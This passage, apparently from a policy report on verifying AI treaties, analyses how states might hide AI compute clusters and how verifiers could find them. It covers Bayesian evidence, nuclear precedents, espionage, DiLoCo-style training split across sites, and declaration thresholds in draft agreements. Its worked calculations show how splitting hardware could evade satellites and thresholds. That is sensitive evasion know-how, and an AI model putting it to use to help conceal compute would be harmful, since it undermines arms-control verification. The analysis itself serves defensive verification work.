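Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a hidden cluster, divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't. If several indicators are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

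Suppose satellite images have drawn a verifier's attention to a building that has a 1 percent chance (odds of 1 to 99) of containing a hidden cluster. The verifier then learns three more things about the building. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Indicator | Chance with a hidden cluster | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady electricity use, day and night | 60% | 12% | 5 |
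| Cooling equipment bought through an intermediary | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Several computer engineers have moved nearby | 30% | 10% | 3 |

The strongest indicator alone would raise the probability from 1 to about 5 percent. All three together multiply the odds by 60:

(1 ÷ 99) × 5 × 4 × 3 = 0.61, or a probability of 38%

That is far too low for an accusation but easily enough for an inspection.

The calculation fails if one innocent fact explains all three indicators. Suppose the table's figures for each single indicator stay the same, but 5 percent of the buildings without hidden clusters are ordinary data centers that do no AI work, and each of these has an 80 percent chance of showing any one indicator. About half of these data centers (0.8³) will show all three. They make up about 2.6 percent of all buildings without hidden clusters, far more than the 0.12 percent that multiplying the table's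 figures would give. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 2.8, and the probability of a hidden cluster falls from 38 percent to less than 3 percent.

Several reports can also come from one bad source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence concluded that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on an informant code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. A verifier should trace each report to its source before counting it as separate evidence.

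A cover story can make a verifier too confident that a building is harmless. If the owner says it is a cold store, that single claim explains the electricity, the cooling and some of the staff. The verifier still needs to check the claim, and shouldn't count each thing it explains as a separate reason for reassurance.

The same problem affects estimates of how well a whole monitoring system works. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. Three methods that each find half of all hidden clusters would together find 87.5 percent of them if their failures were unrelated, but still only 50 percent if all three missed the same clusters.

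### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

Secret nuclear programs are the closest precedent for a hidden cluster, and several went undiscovered for years. The starting dates in the table are approximate.

| Site or program | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in the Gulf War, followed by a defector and inspections |
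| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | A public announcement by an exiled opposition group |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside, obtained by Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | American, British and French intelligence |

These times are measured up to exposure, but intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier. American officials said they had been following Fordow for years before President Obama announced its existence. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days before the announcement, apparently because it realized the plant had been discovered.

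Satellites mostly played a supporting role. They had photographed the building at Al Kibar, but it looked unremarkable, and the photographs from inside showed what it was. Commercial images confirmed Natanz after the exiles had said where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* says that the IAEA's standard safeguards repeatedly missed secret sites, including some in Libya, because they were not designed to find such sites. It also says that no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel under an Additional Protocol. This may be because the protocol's stronger inspection powers discourage cheating, but it also leaves those powers almost untested.

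Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were all exposed before they were finished. But a covert AI effort could produce results within a year of starting up, so detection after two to nine years might come too late. Scher also thinks AI research is harder to find than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs it needs that have a notable physical footprint.

More fundamentally, the record contains only the sites that someone discovered. If a state built ten secret sites and others found five of them after an average of three years, the record would show five successes and an average delay of three years, but omit the other five sites. Records of chip smuggling have the same gap, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled is more than twice the amount in known cases.

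South Africa shows how such gaps can persist. In 1993, it announced that it had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Foreign governments had long suspected a weapons program, but they might never have learned its full extent without the announcement. Few large nuclear programs probably remain unknown, because weapons tests, defectors and changes of government have exposed so many. A covert AI effort would not need a test that foreign sensors could detect, so it could remain unknown for longer.

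### Would espionage find a large effort?

Some participants in the debate over *Plan A* expect spies to find any large covert project. One puts the chance at over 70 percent, in a discussion of projects with about 100,000 hidden chips in a world that had already agreed to dismantle its chip factories. A defender of the scenario thinks someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e, even without better lie detectors or other new technology.

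Their case is plausible because a project of that size has many suppliers and staff, and rival agencies would make finding it a top priority. Baker and colleagues point out that human sources also remain useful when an operator splits the hardware across sites, because more sites generally mean more accomplices.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is much more doubtful. It argues that governments would have to follow work at many laboratories and sites while facing intense counterespionage and disinformation. It also cites DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior American policymakers even though the company operated openly. A false alarm could also be dangerous if it led one state to sabotage another's lawful project.

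The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because American agencies apparently failed to judge how good a known company's methods were, whereas a verifier would only need to learn that an undeclared cluster existed. The point about counterespionage is stronger. Former American officials say China killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes further restrictions on information and more conspicuous counterintelligence since then.

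Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have efforts of different sizes in mind. A 70 percent chance is reasonable for several hundred thousand H100e, since the staffing estimate gives 74 percent within a year for the high case even at the lower rate of informing. At the same rate, it gives only 6 percent for the low case. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They also think it is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

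The odds also depend on which state is cheating. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese agencies have an easier task than American ones, because American laboratories have lax security and an open society limits counterintelligence. An agreement that relied mainly on espionage would therefore protect China better than the United States, so American negotiators have a particular reason to insist on inspections.

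## Can the work be split among many small sites?

A covert effort could run its agents and most of its experiments at many small sites with little loss. It could also split a large training run among about ten sites, though the run would take longer. Small sites are harder to detect by satellite, but using more sites gives informants and investigators more to find.

### Agents and experiments

Agents are the easiest part of the work to split among sites because they exchange mainly text and code. In the earlier worked example, each agent writes 14 tokens a second and reads 147 new ones. At about four bytes per token, that is 5 kilobits a second. Even if all this text traveled between sites, 30,000 agents would need only about 155 megabits a second, which a good office connection can carry. But sending a site a new model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 0.8 terabytes, would take nearly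 two hours at 1 gigabit a second (Gbps).

The seven or so racks that run 30,000 agents don't have to be in the same building, but each site needs enough chips to hold the model, which for V4 Pro means three B300s. Very small sites waste hardware, because an operator using single eight-chip servers would need roughly three times as much as one using 72-chip racks.

Most experiments also fit on one site. An effort with ten equal sites could run any test that needs up to a tenth of its chips without connecting the sites. Only the largest tests, which predict full-scale results best, would need more than one site.

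Reinforcement learning can also be split fairly well, because each site can have the model attempt tasks separately and send back the text. The sites can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with more than 800 groups of chips. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. The low case of 4,100 H100e does all its training by reinforcement learning, so splitting it would reduce efficiency only slightly.

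### Why large training runs need fast links

In each step of ordinary training, the model processes a batch of text and the chips calculate a small correction to every parameter. When several sites train one model, each site holds a copy and processes part of the batch. The sites must then combine their corrections before any of them can start the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips normally update each other several times a second.

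Two formulas show what this costs:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed + signal delay

share of time lost = time per exchange ÷ (time per exchange + computing time between exchanges)

The 2 appears because each site both sends its own corrections and receives the combined ones. The second formula assumes the chips sit idle during the exchange.

Epoch AI applies the first formula to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), trained over home connections of 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per parameter, one exchange takes about 8 days. Training takes about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

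Large companies can solve the problem with faster links. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept more than 96 percent of its single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Distance would be a minor obstacle, since signals would need only 24 milliseconds to cross the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The amount of data would be a larger one, because each link would have to carry 6 million Gbps, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

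Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. But the smallest site would have 300 megawatts of power capacity, and construction crews would have to lay thousands of kilometers of cable. A verifier would easily notice a site that large or the cable construction.

### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then average how far their copies have moved:

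average change = sum over all sites of (parameters before − parameters after) ÷ number of sites

A second update rule uses this average to adjust the shared model, and every site continues training from the result. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, the total data they send falls by a factor of H. Each exchange is still as large as before, so a later version divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. Sites can also round the numbers they send to fewer bits.

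Suppose the middle case's 16,600 H100e are split equally among ten sites, each with a 10 Gbps link, and train a model with 100 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a training step on a batch of 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 operations. If the chips run at 25 percent of their peak 16-bit rate, they finish a step in about 1.5 seconds. Signal delay is negligible.

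| Method | Time per exchange | Computing between exchanges | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step, 16 bits per parameter | 320 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 99.5% |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 320 seconds | 150 seconds | 68% |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 80 seconds | 150 seconds | 35% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 80 seconds | 750 seconds | 10% |

If training continues during the exchange, even most of the last 10 percent disappears.

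Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split. The sites must exchange changes to all the parameters, but each token uses only a few of them, so the sites have less computing to do between exchanges. For a model of V4 Pro's size, the method in the last row would lose 78 percent of its time on the same links. Links of 100 Gbps would reduce the loss to about 26 percent.

Training a model also takes much more memory than running it, because the chips store corrections and other working data alongside the parameters. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a model of V4 Pro's size needs about 26 terabytes at every site, which is the memory of about 90 B300s. Some developers avoid this minimum by dividing the model itself among sites, but they have published results only for much smaller models.

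DiLoCo also makes the model learn less from the same compute, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one is like dividing the training compute by 1.5, and that using 10,000 sites would be like dividing it by about 6. On the same trend, the divisor is 1.6 for ten sites and 2.5 for a hundred. In the middle case, the effort could do a year's worth of final training runs in about a month at one site. The same runs would take nearly two months if split across ten sites, after including this loss and the 10 percent lost to exchanges.

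The penalty may be smaller for large models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters across eight separate groups of chips and found no meaningful loss on benchmarks. However, leading models are far larger, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still describes poorer merging of the copies as the tradeoff for DiLoCo's savings.

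### Training runs across sites

The table lists some of the largest public efforts. A site means a separately connected group of chips, so some sites may have shared a building.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Links | Speed or time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test | 340 billion | 2 | Not stated | Less than 4% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | 18% |
| Google's test | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gbps | Not stated |
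| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | Internet | 5.5% |
| 0G Labs' claim | 107 billion | Not stated | 1 Gbps | Not stated |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. The run used links that Google's data centers could get without a special network.

The best-documented large training run over the internet is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which was open to anyone with at least eight B200 chips. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time. They trained for 20 minutes, spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, and repeated the cycle until the model had processed 1.1 trillion tokens. To save bandwidth, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, rounded to 2 bits. This reduced the data sent 146-fold, even counting the labels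 that showed which parameters the changes applied to.

The published link speeds seem too low to explain the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, at which fetching 19 other participants' updates would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would fit a speed of 500 megabytes a second, or 4 gigabits, so the published limit may be in the wrong units. Data centers can easily get links that fast, but most homes can't.

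The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text. The finished model did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer data and methods may explain part of the result.

In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record, claiming to have trained a larger model eight months earlier. 0G Labs has promised to repeat the training publicly and release the model, which would let others check the claim.

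All the training runs done over the internet are small by the standards of leading companies. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fortieth of what GPT-4's training took. The middle case's final runs would together take about 25 times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. It still doubts that internet projects will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. It is more optimistic about bandwidth, and thinks it is technically feasible to train over the internet at the scale of leading models.

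A state that has already diverted its chips doesn't have the volunteers' problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train over the internet. A covert effort could combine a company's central control with a community's small sites, which would make it easier to run than a volunteer network. Nobody has publicly trained a model at the middle case's scale over links like these, but a verifier should assume that a capable state could.

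### What splitting changes for a verifier

The next table shows the middle case split equally among smaller sites, assuming that each keeps one technician and one guard on duty around the clock, which takes about ten people per site. The number of people who build the sites, obtain the hardware and do the research stays at 340.

| | 1 site | 10 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per site | 16,600 H100e | 1,660 H100e | 166 H100e |
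| IT power per site | 14 to 35 MW | 1.4 to 3.5 MW | 0.14 to 0.35 MW |
| People running and guarding the sites | 60 | 100 | 1,000 |
| People in total | 400 | 440 | 1,340 |
| Chance of an informant within a year, at 0.05% per person | 18% | 20% | 49% |

The staffing figures are guesses, and they would be lower if technicians each covered several sites. But more sites mean more landlords, electricians and neighbors, who are not counted in the table.

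Splitting the middle case among many sites would make it only slightly harder to find by satellite, because satellites would probably miss it even at a single site. Splitting the high case would make it much harder to find. At one site, its 262,000 H100e would draw 220 to 550 megawatts, well above the 50 to 100 megawatts that satellites can probably find. If they were divided among ten sites, each site would draw 22 to 55 megawatts, mostly below that range.

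Chip accounting works as well against many small sites as against one large site, since the same number of chips is missing. It may work slightly better, because a divided effort needs extra chips to make up for lost efficiency.

Splitting also creates network traffic that a single site wouldn't have. In the last row of the training example, each site sends and receives 100 gigabytes every 14 minutes, or about 10 terabytes a day. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its volume, timing or destination, so an intelligence agency with access to the network might notice a group of buildings that exchange data on the same schedule. Agents working separately would produce much less traffic, and it wouldn't follow a shared schedule.

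### The chance of finding at least one site

The formula for informants also works for sites, if p is the chance of finding each of n sites and each discovery is independent of the others:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 5 percent chance per site, the verifier has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of ten sites.

The formula also shows how far the chance of finding each site can fall before splitting the work helps the operator. Suppose a verifier would have a 50 percent chance of finding the whole effort at one site. If the operator divides the effort among ten sites, the verifier needs only a 6.7 percent chance of finding each to have the same 50 percent chance of finding at least one. With a hundred sites, 0.7 percent is enough. Informants might meet that standard, since even a small site needs staff, but satellites probably wouldn't.

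Discoveries are rarely independent, though. One state builds all the sites, often to the same design, and one security service protects them. A method that fails at the first site is therefore likely to fail at the rest. A simple way to include this is to suppose that the method works against this operator with probability q and otherwise finds nothing:

chance of finding at least one site = q × [1 − (1 − p ÷ q)^n]

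Each site's overall chance of discovery is still p, but the total chance cannot exceed q. The table uses invented values of 5 percent for p and 20 percent for q.

| Number of sites | Independent detection | Correlated detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% |

When the chances of detecting each site are correlated, splitting the work among more than about ten sites adds almost nothing to the overall chance of detection. A verifier then gains more from adding a different method than from searching more with the same one. Three independent methods, each with at most a 20 percent chance of detection, could together reach 49 percent. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for a similar reason, but the three that apply to hidden sites all depend on people, so a good security service could weaken them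 together.

### What one site reveals about the others

When detection is correlated across sites, the first site is harder to find, but finding it makes the others easier to find. In the example with ten sites, finding one shows that the method works against this operator, which raises the chance of finding each remaining site from 5 to 25 percent. The verifier then has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one more, compared with 37 percent if detection is independent.

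Inspectors can also follow evidence from the site itself, such as suppliers' invoices, staff records and the addresses its computers contacted. A site that took part in DiLoCo training would normally hold a complete copy of the model, which would show how far the research had advanced. In the version that Douillard and colleagues tested, a central computer records how many steps each group of chips has completed and how many tokens the group has processed. Inspectors who found that computer could learn how many other groups there were and how much each had contributed. A site that only ran agents would reveal less, since it might hold nothing but a published model and the agents' work.

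Closing one site wouldn't stop the effort, because agents elsewhere would keep working. Douillard reports that in Google's tests, training continued after the loss of entire groups of chips. With ten equal sites, the operator would lose a tenth of its hardware, and it could claim that the site was an isolated violation. Serial numbers would help inspectors test that claim. If they traced the site's 700 chips to a shipment of 5,000, they would know to look for the other 4,300.

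## What cluster sizes would draft agreements require states to declare?

The most detailed draft agreement would make states declare every cluster of more than 16 H100e, the computing power of two eight-chip H100 servers. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required reports only on clusters of roughly 50,000 H100e or more. Hiding the middle case of 16,600 H100e would therefore violate the draft agreement, but the US order would not have required anyone to report it.

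A declaration threshold saves inspectors from having to prove what a hidden cluster was doing. Suppose an agreement banned automated AI research but set no threshold. A state whose secret site was discovered could claim that the site ran chatbots or weather forecasts, and could delete the evidence before inspectors arrived. If the agreement also requires states to declare all clusters above a certain size, inspectors can prove a violation by counting the chips in an undeclared cluster. Below that size, undeclared hardware is lawful and inspectors have to prove misuse.

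### The 16-chip limit

The draft is the work of Scher and colleagues, of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They published it in November 2025. Its limit applies to any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more memory, which means more than 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same group if they meet any one of three conditions:

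- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbps.
- They are networked to work together.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the limit. Two don't, because they come to exactly 16 chips.

States would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared sites. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into larger shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Each state would submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until someone destroyed them under supervision.

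The draft also bans training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or further training an existing model with more than 10^23. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds these limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove intent either.

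Scher and colleagues give four reasons for choosing 16:

1. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a banned training run would be impractically slow.
2. The training that so few chips can do in a reasonable time probably poses little risk, provided that the agreement also bans most AI research.
3. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many.
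4. Smaller clusters are harder to find, which makes a lower limit less practical. They would still consider lowering it to 8.

### What 16 H100e can do

The training times are correct if the chips achieve half their peak 8-bit rate, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic but realistic:

operations in a year = 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 per second × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds = 5 × 10^23

That is half the limit for new models but five times the limit for further training of existing ones. They explain the number 16 without mentioning the second comparison. An undeclared cluster of the permitted size could pass 10^23 operations in 73 days. Reaching that total with reinforcement learning would take two years at the rate assumed in the low case.

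Sixteen H100s draw 11 kilowatts alone, about 24 with the rest of their servers, and about 31 with cooling. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the total would be about 18 kilowatts. An average American home draws about 1.1 kilowatts by Scher and Thiergart's figures, so 31 kilowatts is equivalent to about 28 homes. Scher and colleagues compare a single H100 to an average home, but its 700 watts is less than that figure.

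None of the four reasons concerns research agents. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run about 120 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The memory limit allows only four B300s, which could run about 80. If matching one researcher takes between 1 and 100 agents, either cluster could do the work of anywhere from one researcher to about a hundred. When Scher and colleagues wrote, existing AI didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by itself. They acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The 16-H100 limit comes from an analysis of training and would need a new justification for automated research.

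### Other proposals and domestic rules

*Plan A* would register chips much more broadly. It would require nearly all AI chips to be in licensed data centers, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites", overseen by American and Chinese auditors. Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. Alexander mentions no minimum size for these duties, so the threshold could be a single chip. The AI Futures Project still expects about 1.5 percent of computing power to escape oversight.

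The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is a study of verification methods, not a draft agreement. Still, its pessimistic assumptions about split training and better algorithms support a low threshold for declaring clusters.

Governments chose much higher numbers for domestic purposes. The US executive order of October 2023 covered clusters in a single data center with links faster than 100 Gbps and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. It didn't specify the number format, so the limit could mean about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate or 100,000 at their 16-bit rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

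An American export rule published that same month limited how many chips foreign buyers could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the rule was meant to prevent the diversion of chips to China, increasingly through third countries. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most companies had to comply.

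| Rule | Status | Applies to | Limit as written | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan A* | Treaty proposal | Hardware | Nearly all AI chips | No stated minimum |
| Scher and colleagues | Treaty proposal | Hardware | 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 or fewer |
| Baker and colleagues | Proposal for verifying treaties | Hardware | Thousands of chips for several months | Thousands |
| US export rule, exemption per buyer | Former rule, abandoned 2025 | Hardware | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
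| US export rule, cap for most countries | Former rule, abandoned 2025 | Hardware | 790 million TPP through 2027 | 50,000 |
| US order of 2023 | Former law, revoked 2025 | Hardware | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, approval needed | Treaty proposal | Training runs | 10^22 operations | 0.3 for a year |
| Scher and colleagues, ban for existing models | Treaty proposal | Training runs | 10^23 operations | 3 for a year |
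| Scher and colleagues, ban for new models | Treaty proposal | Training runs | 10^24 operations | 32 for a year |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Law in force | Training runs | 10^25 operations | 320 for a year |
| US order of 2023 | Former law, revoked 2025 | Training runs | 10^26 operations | 3,200 for a year |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force | Training runs | 10^26 operations | 3,200 for a year |

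The chip counts in the training rows are based on half the peak 8-bit rate. They would be four times as high at the lower efficiency assumed for GPT-4 (25 percent of the 16-bit rate).

A treaty's hardware limit has to be low enough to support its training limit, because chips are easier to check than training runs. Under the draft, a cluster of the permitted size would need two years to complete a banned training run for a new model. Under the American order, a cluster just below 50,000 H100e could have trained a reportable model in a little over three weeks. That was acceptable in a domestic rule because companies also had to report the training. In a treaty, a hardware limit that high would let a state train a leading model on hardware it never had to declare.

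### Who would have to declare

A limit of 16 H100e covers many university clusters. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 752 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at Berzelius in Sweden, 440 at Delta in the United States and 416 at Jean Zay in France. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100e, so each cluster has between 130 and 240 H100e. A training run using all of Berzelius would pass 10^22 operations in about a day, and the university would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run first.

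The memory limit covers even smaller clusters. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes each exceed it, although they supply only about 5 H100e. Ten H200s also exceed it. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The draft also covers hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be used for it. About 50 high-end gaming cards in one building would have to be declared, which would affect some animation studios but almost no hobbyists. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to declare its chips, since even the minimum of eight B200s is about 18 H100e.

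Scher and colleagues don't think moving a small cluster would be very burdensome, because many people already rent computers and use them remotely. The burden would be small for a university group that submits jobs and waits for results. A hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere, or a factory whose machines need immediate responses, would have more trouble.

Alexander compares chip regulation to the rules for controlled medicines, which are tiresome for doctors but haven't led to general surveillance. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he guesses that *Plan A* would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He also notes that since January 2026, the United States has required chipmakers to check their customers, and their customers' customers,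 for some exports to China. His comparison is persuasive for chip factories and cloud companies, which have compliance staff, but less so for a laboratory with 17 chips.

*Plan A* would leave ordinary phones and laptops unregulated. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production of these devices were on course to double, the group would consider limiting it or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

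A higher threshold would exempt most of these users, but it would also let a covert effort split its chips among a few sites, each small enough that it would not have to be declared.

| Threshold | Sites needed to keep 16,600 H100e at or below it | Agents at one site | Time for one site to reach 10^24 operations | How hard Scher and colleagues think such clusters are to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
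| 16 H100e | 1,038 | 80 to 120 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 H100e | 166 | 2,300 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 H100e | 17 | 23,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 H100e | 2 | 230,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 H100e | 1 | 2.3 million | 3 hours | Easy |

The agent numbers in every row but the first assume GB300 racks. At a threshold of 1,000 H100e, a state could split the whole middle case across 17 sites without declaring any of them. At a threshold of 16 H100e, it would need more than a thousand sites. The lower threshold would limit training more than the agents, because 1,280 gigabytes of memory per site is enough to train a model of only about 80 billion parameters unless the operator splits the model between sites.

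A high threshold also weakens chip accounting. If only 1 percent of a world stock of 45 million H100e were in clusters too small to declare, 450,000 H100e would be lawfully unregistered, and a covert effort could take its chips from these.

### Adding up one owner's chips

The draft adds up chips by place, connection and shared work, but not by owner. If three companies each keep one eight-chip server in the same rented building, the servers together form a covered cluster, though no company has more than 8 H100e. A state with 1,038 unconnected sites of 16 H100e each has no covered cluster, at least on a simple count.

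Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding states to split up chips, or rotate them among sites, to avoid the rule. Inspectors would then have to show why the state had arranged its chips that way, or that the sites were working together, which is the kind of proof a threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

The 25 Gbps condition helps only partly. Ten sites with 10 Gbps links would exceed it if inspectors add the links together, as the definition seems to require, but not if they judge each link separately. Agents exchange so little data that only the condition about working together would cover them.

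Counting all chips under common control would close much of this gap. Two sites of 16 H100e with the same owner would then be a violation, regardless of how they were connected. The abandoned export rule similarly added up each buyer's imports over a year. Owners could still use front companies to hide their holdings, as some chip smugglers allegedly have. The rule would also need to define common control for states, because a government that owns most of its country's universities might otherwise have to declare every chip in them. A cap on each country's total undeclared chips, estimated from sales records, would avoid that problem.

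Chips might eventually enforce a cluster limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes functions that could restrict how many AI chips an owner can connect. These functions would do little to stop agents that need only slow links between chips, and older chips lack them.

Training limits raise the same question, because the draft counts the operations in a training run but doesn't say whether to add up several runs on the same model. An operator could train an existing model with 9 × 10^22 operations, stop, and start again. Negotiators could fix this by counting all the training a model has received since the agreement began.

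### Changing the number

Any fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to stay as strict as 16 H100e is today, a limit would have to fall to about 5 H100e after one year and below 1 after three. Their draft agreement would ban most research on algorithms to slow this trend, and would let its technical body test newly trained models to check whether the limits are still low enough.

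The director of that body could change the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approved it by consensus. Either government could therefore stop a stricter limit from becoming permanent. Review conferences would take place only every three years, and the appropriate limit might fall 27-fold between them.

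Domestic regulators need less agreement to change a threshold. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and the European Commission can amend the threshold in the AI Act. A treaty can't easily copy this, because states are unlikely to let an outside body tighten their obligations indefinitely. They could instead agree in advance on a schedule of automatic reductions in the limit that the council could cancel only by consensus, so a single member's veto would keep the reductions in place.

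### Rules that verifiers can't fully enforce

Scher and colleagues plan to find the largest clusters first. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the rest, between 16 and 100 H100e, would take about two years, which conflicts with their own 120-day deadline for locating and consolidating every covered cluster. A government could break the agreement on day 121 just because it hadn't yet found a small company's servers, and other states would have trouble telling this from deliberate cheating.

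Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services can probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e. That is plausible for commercial sites but optimistic for sites that a state is hiding, since satellites alone would probably miss them at that size. For clusters of 16 H100e, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on supply records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers, and not on satellites or power data.

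A limit below the smallest detectable size can still be useful. A technician who installs 40 chips in an unregistered room would know the room is illegal, and could report it, without knowing its purpose. If inspectors found the room by luck, they could establish a violation without reconstructing what the chips had done.

If many people broke the limit by accident, a serious violation could go unnoticed among the minor ones. Negotiators have sometimes avoided rules they couldn't check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and Scher and colleagues cite this precedent for introducing their own limit in stages. Under a permanent version, national authorities would register every cluster above 16 H100e, but other states would treat an undeclared cluster as a treaty breach only if it exceeded a higher limit or if one owner had several. This would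 reduce accidental breaches, but it would leave oversight of the smallest clusters to the government that might be cheating.

The draft's inspection rules would limit enforcement for clusters of any size. They allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory.

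## When does the necessary hardware become too small to detect?

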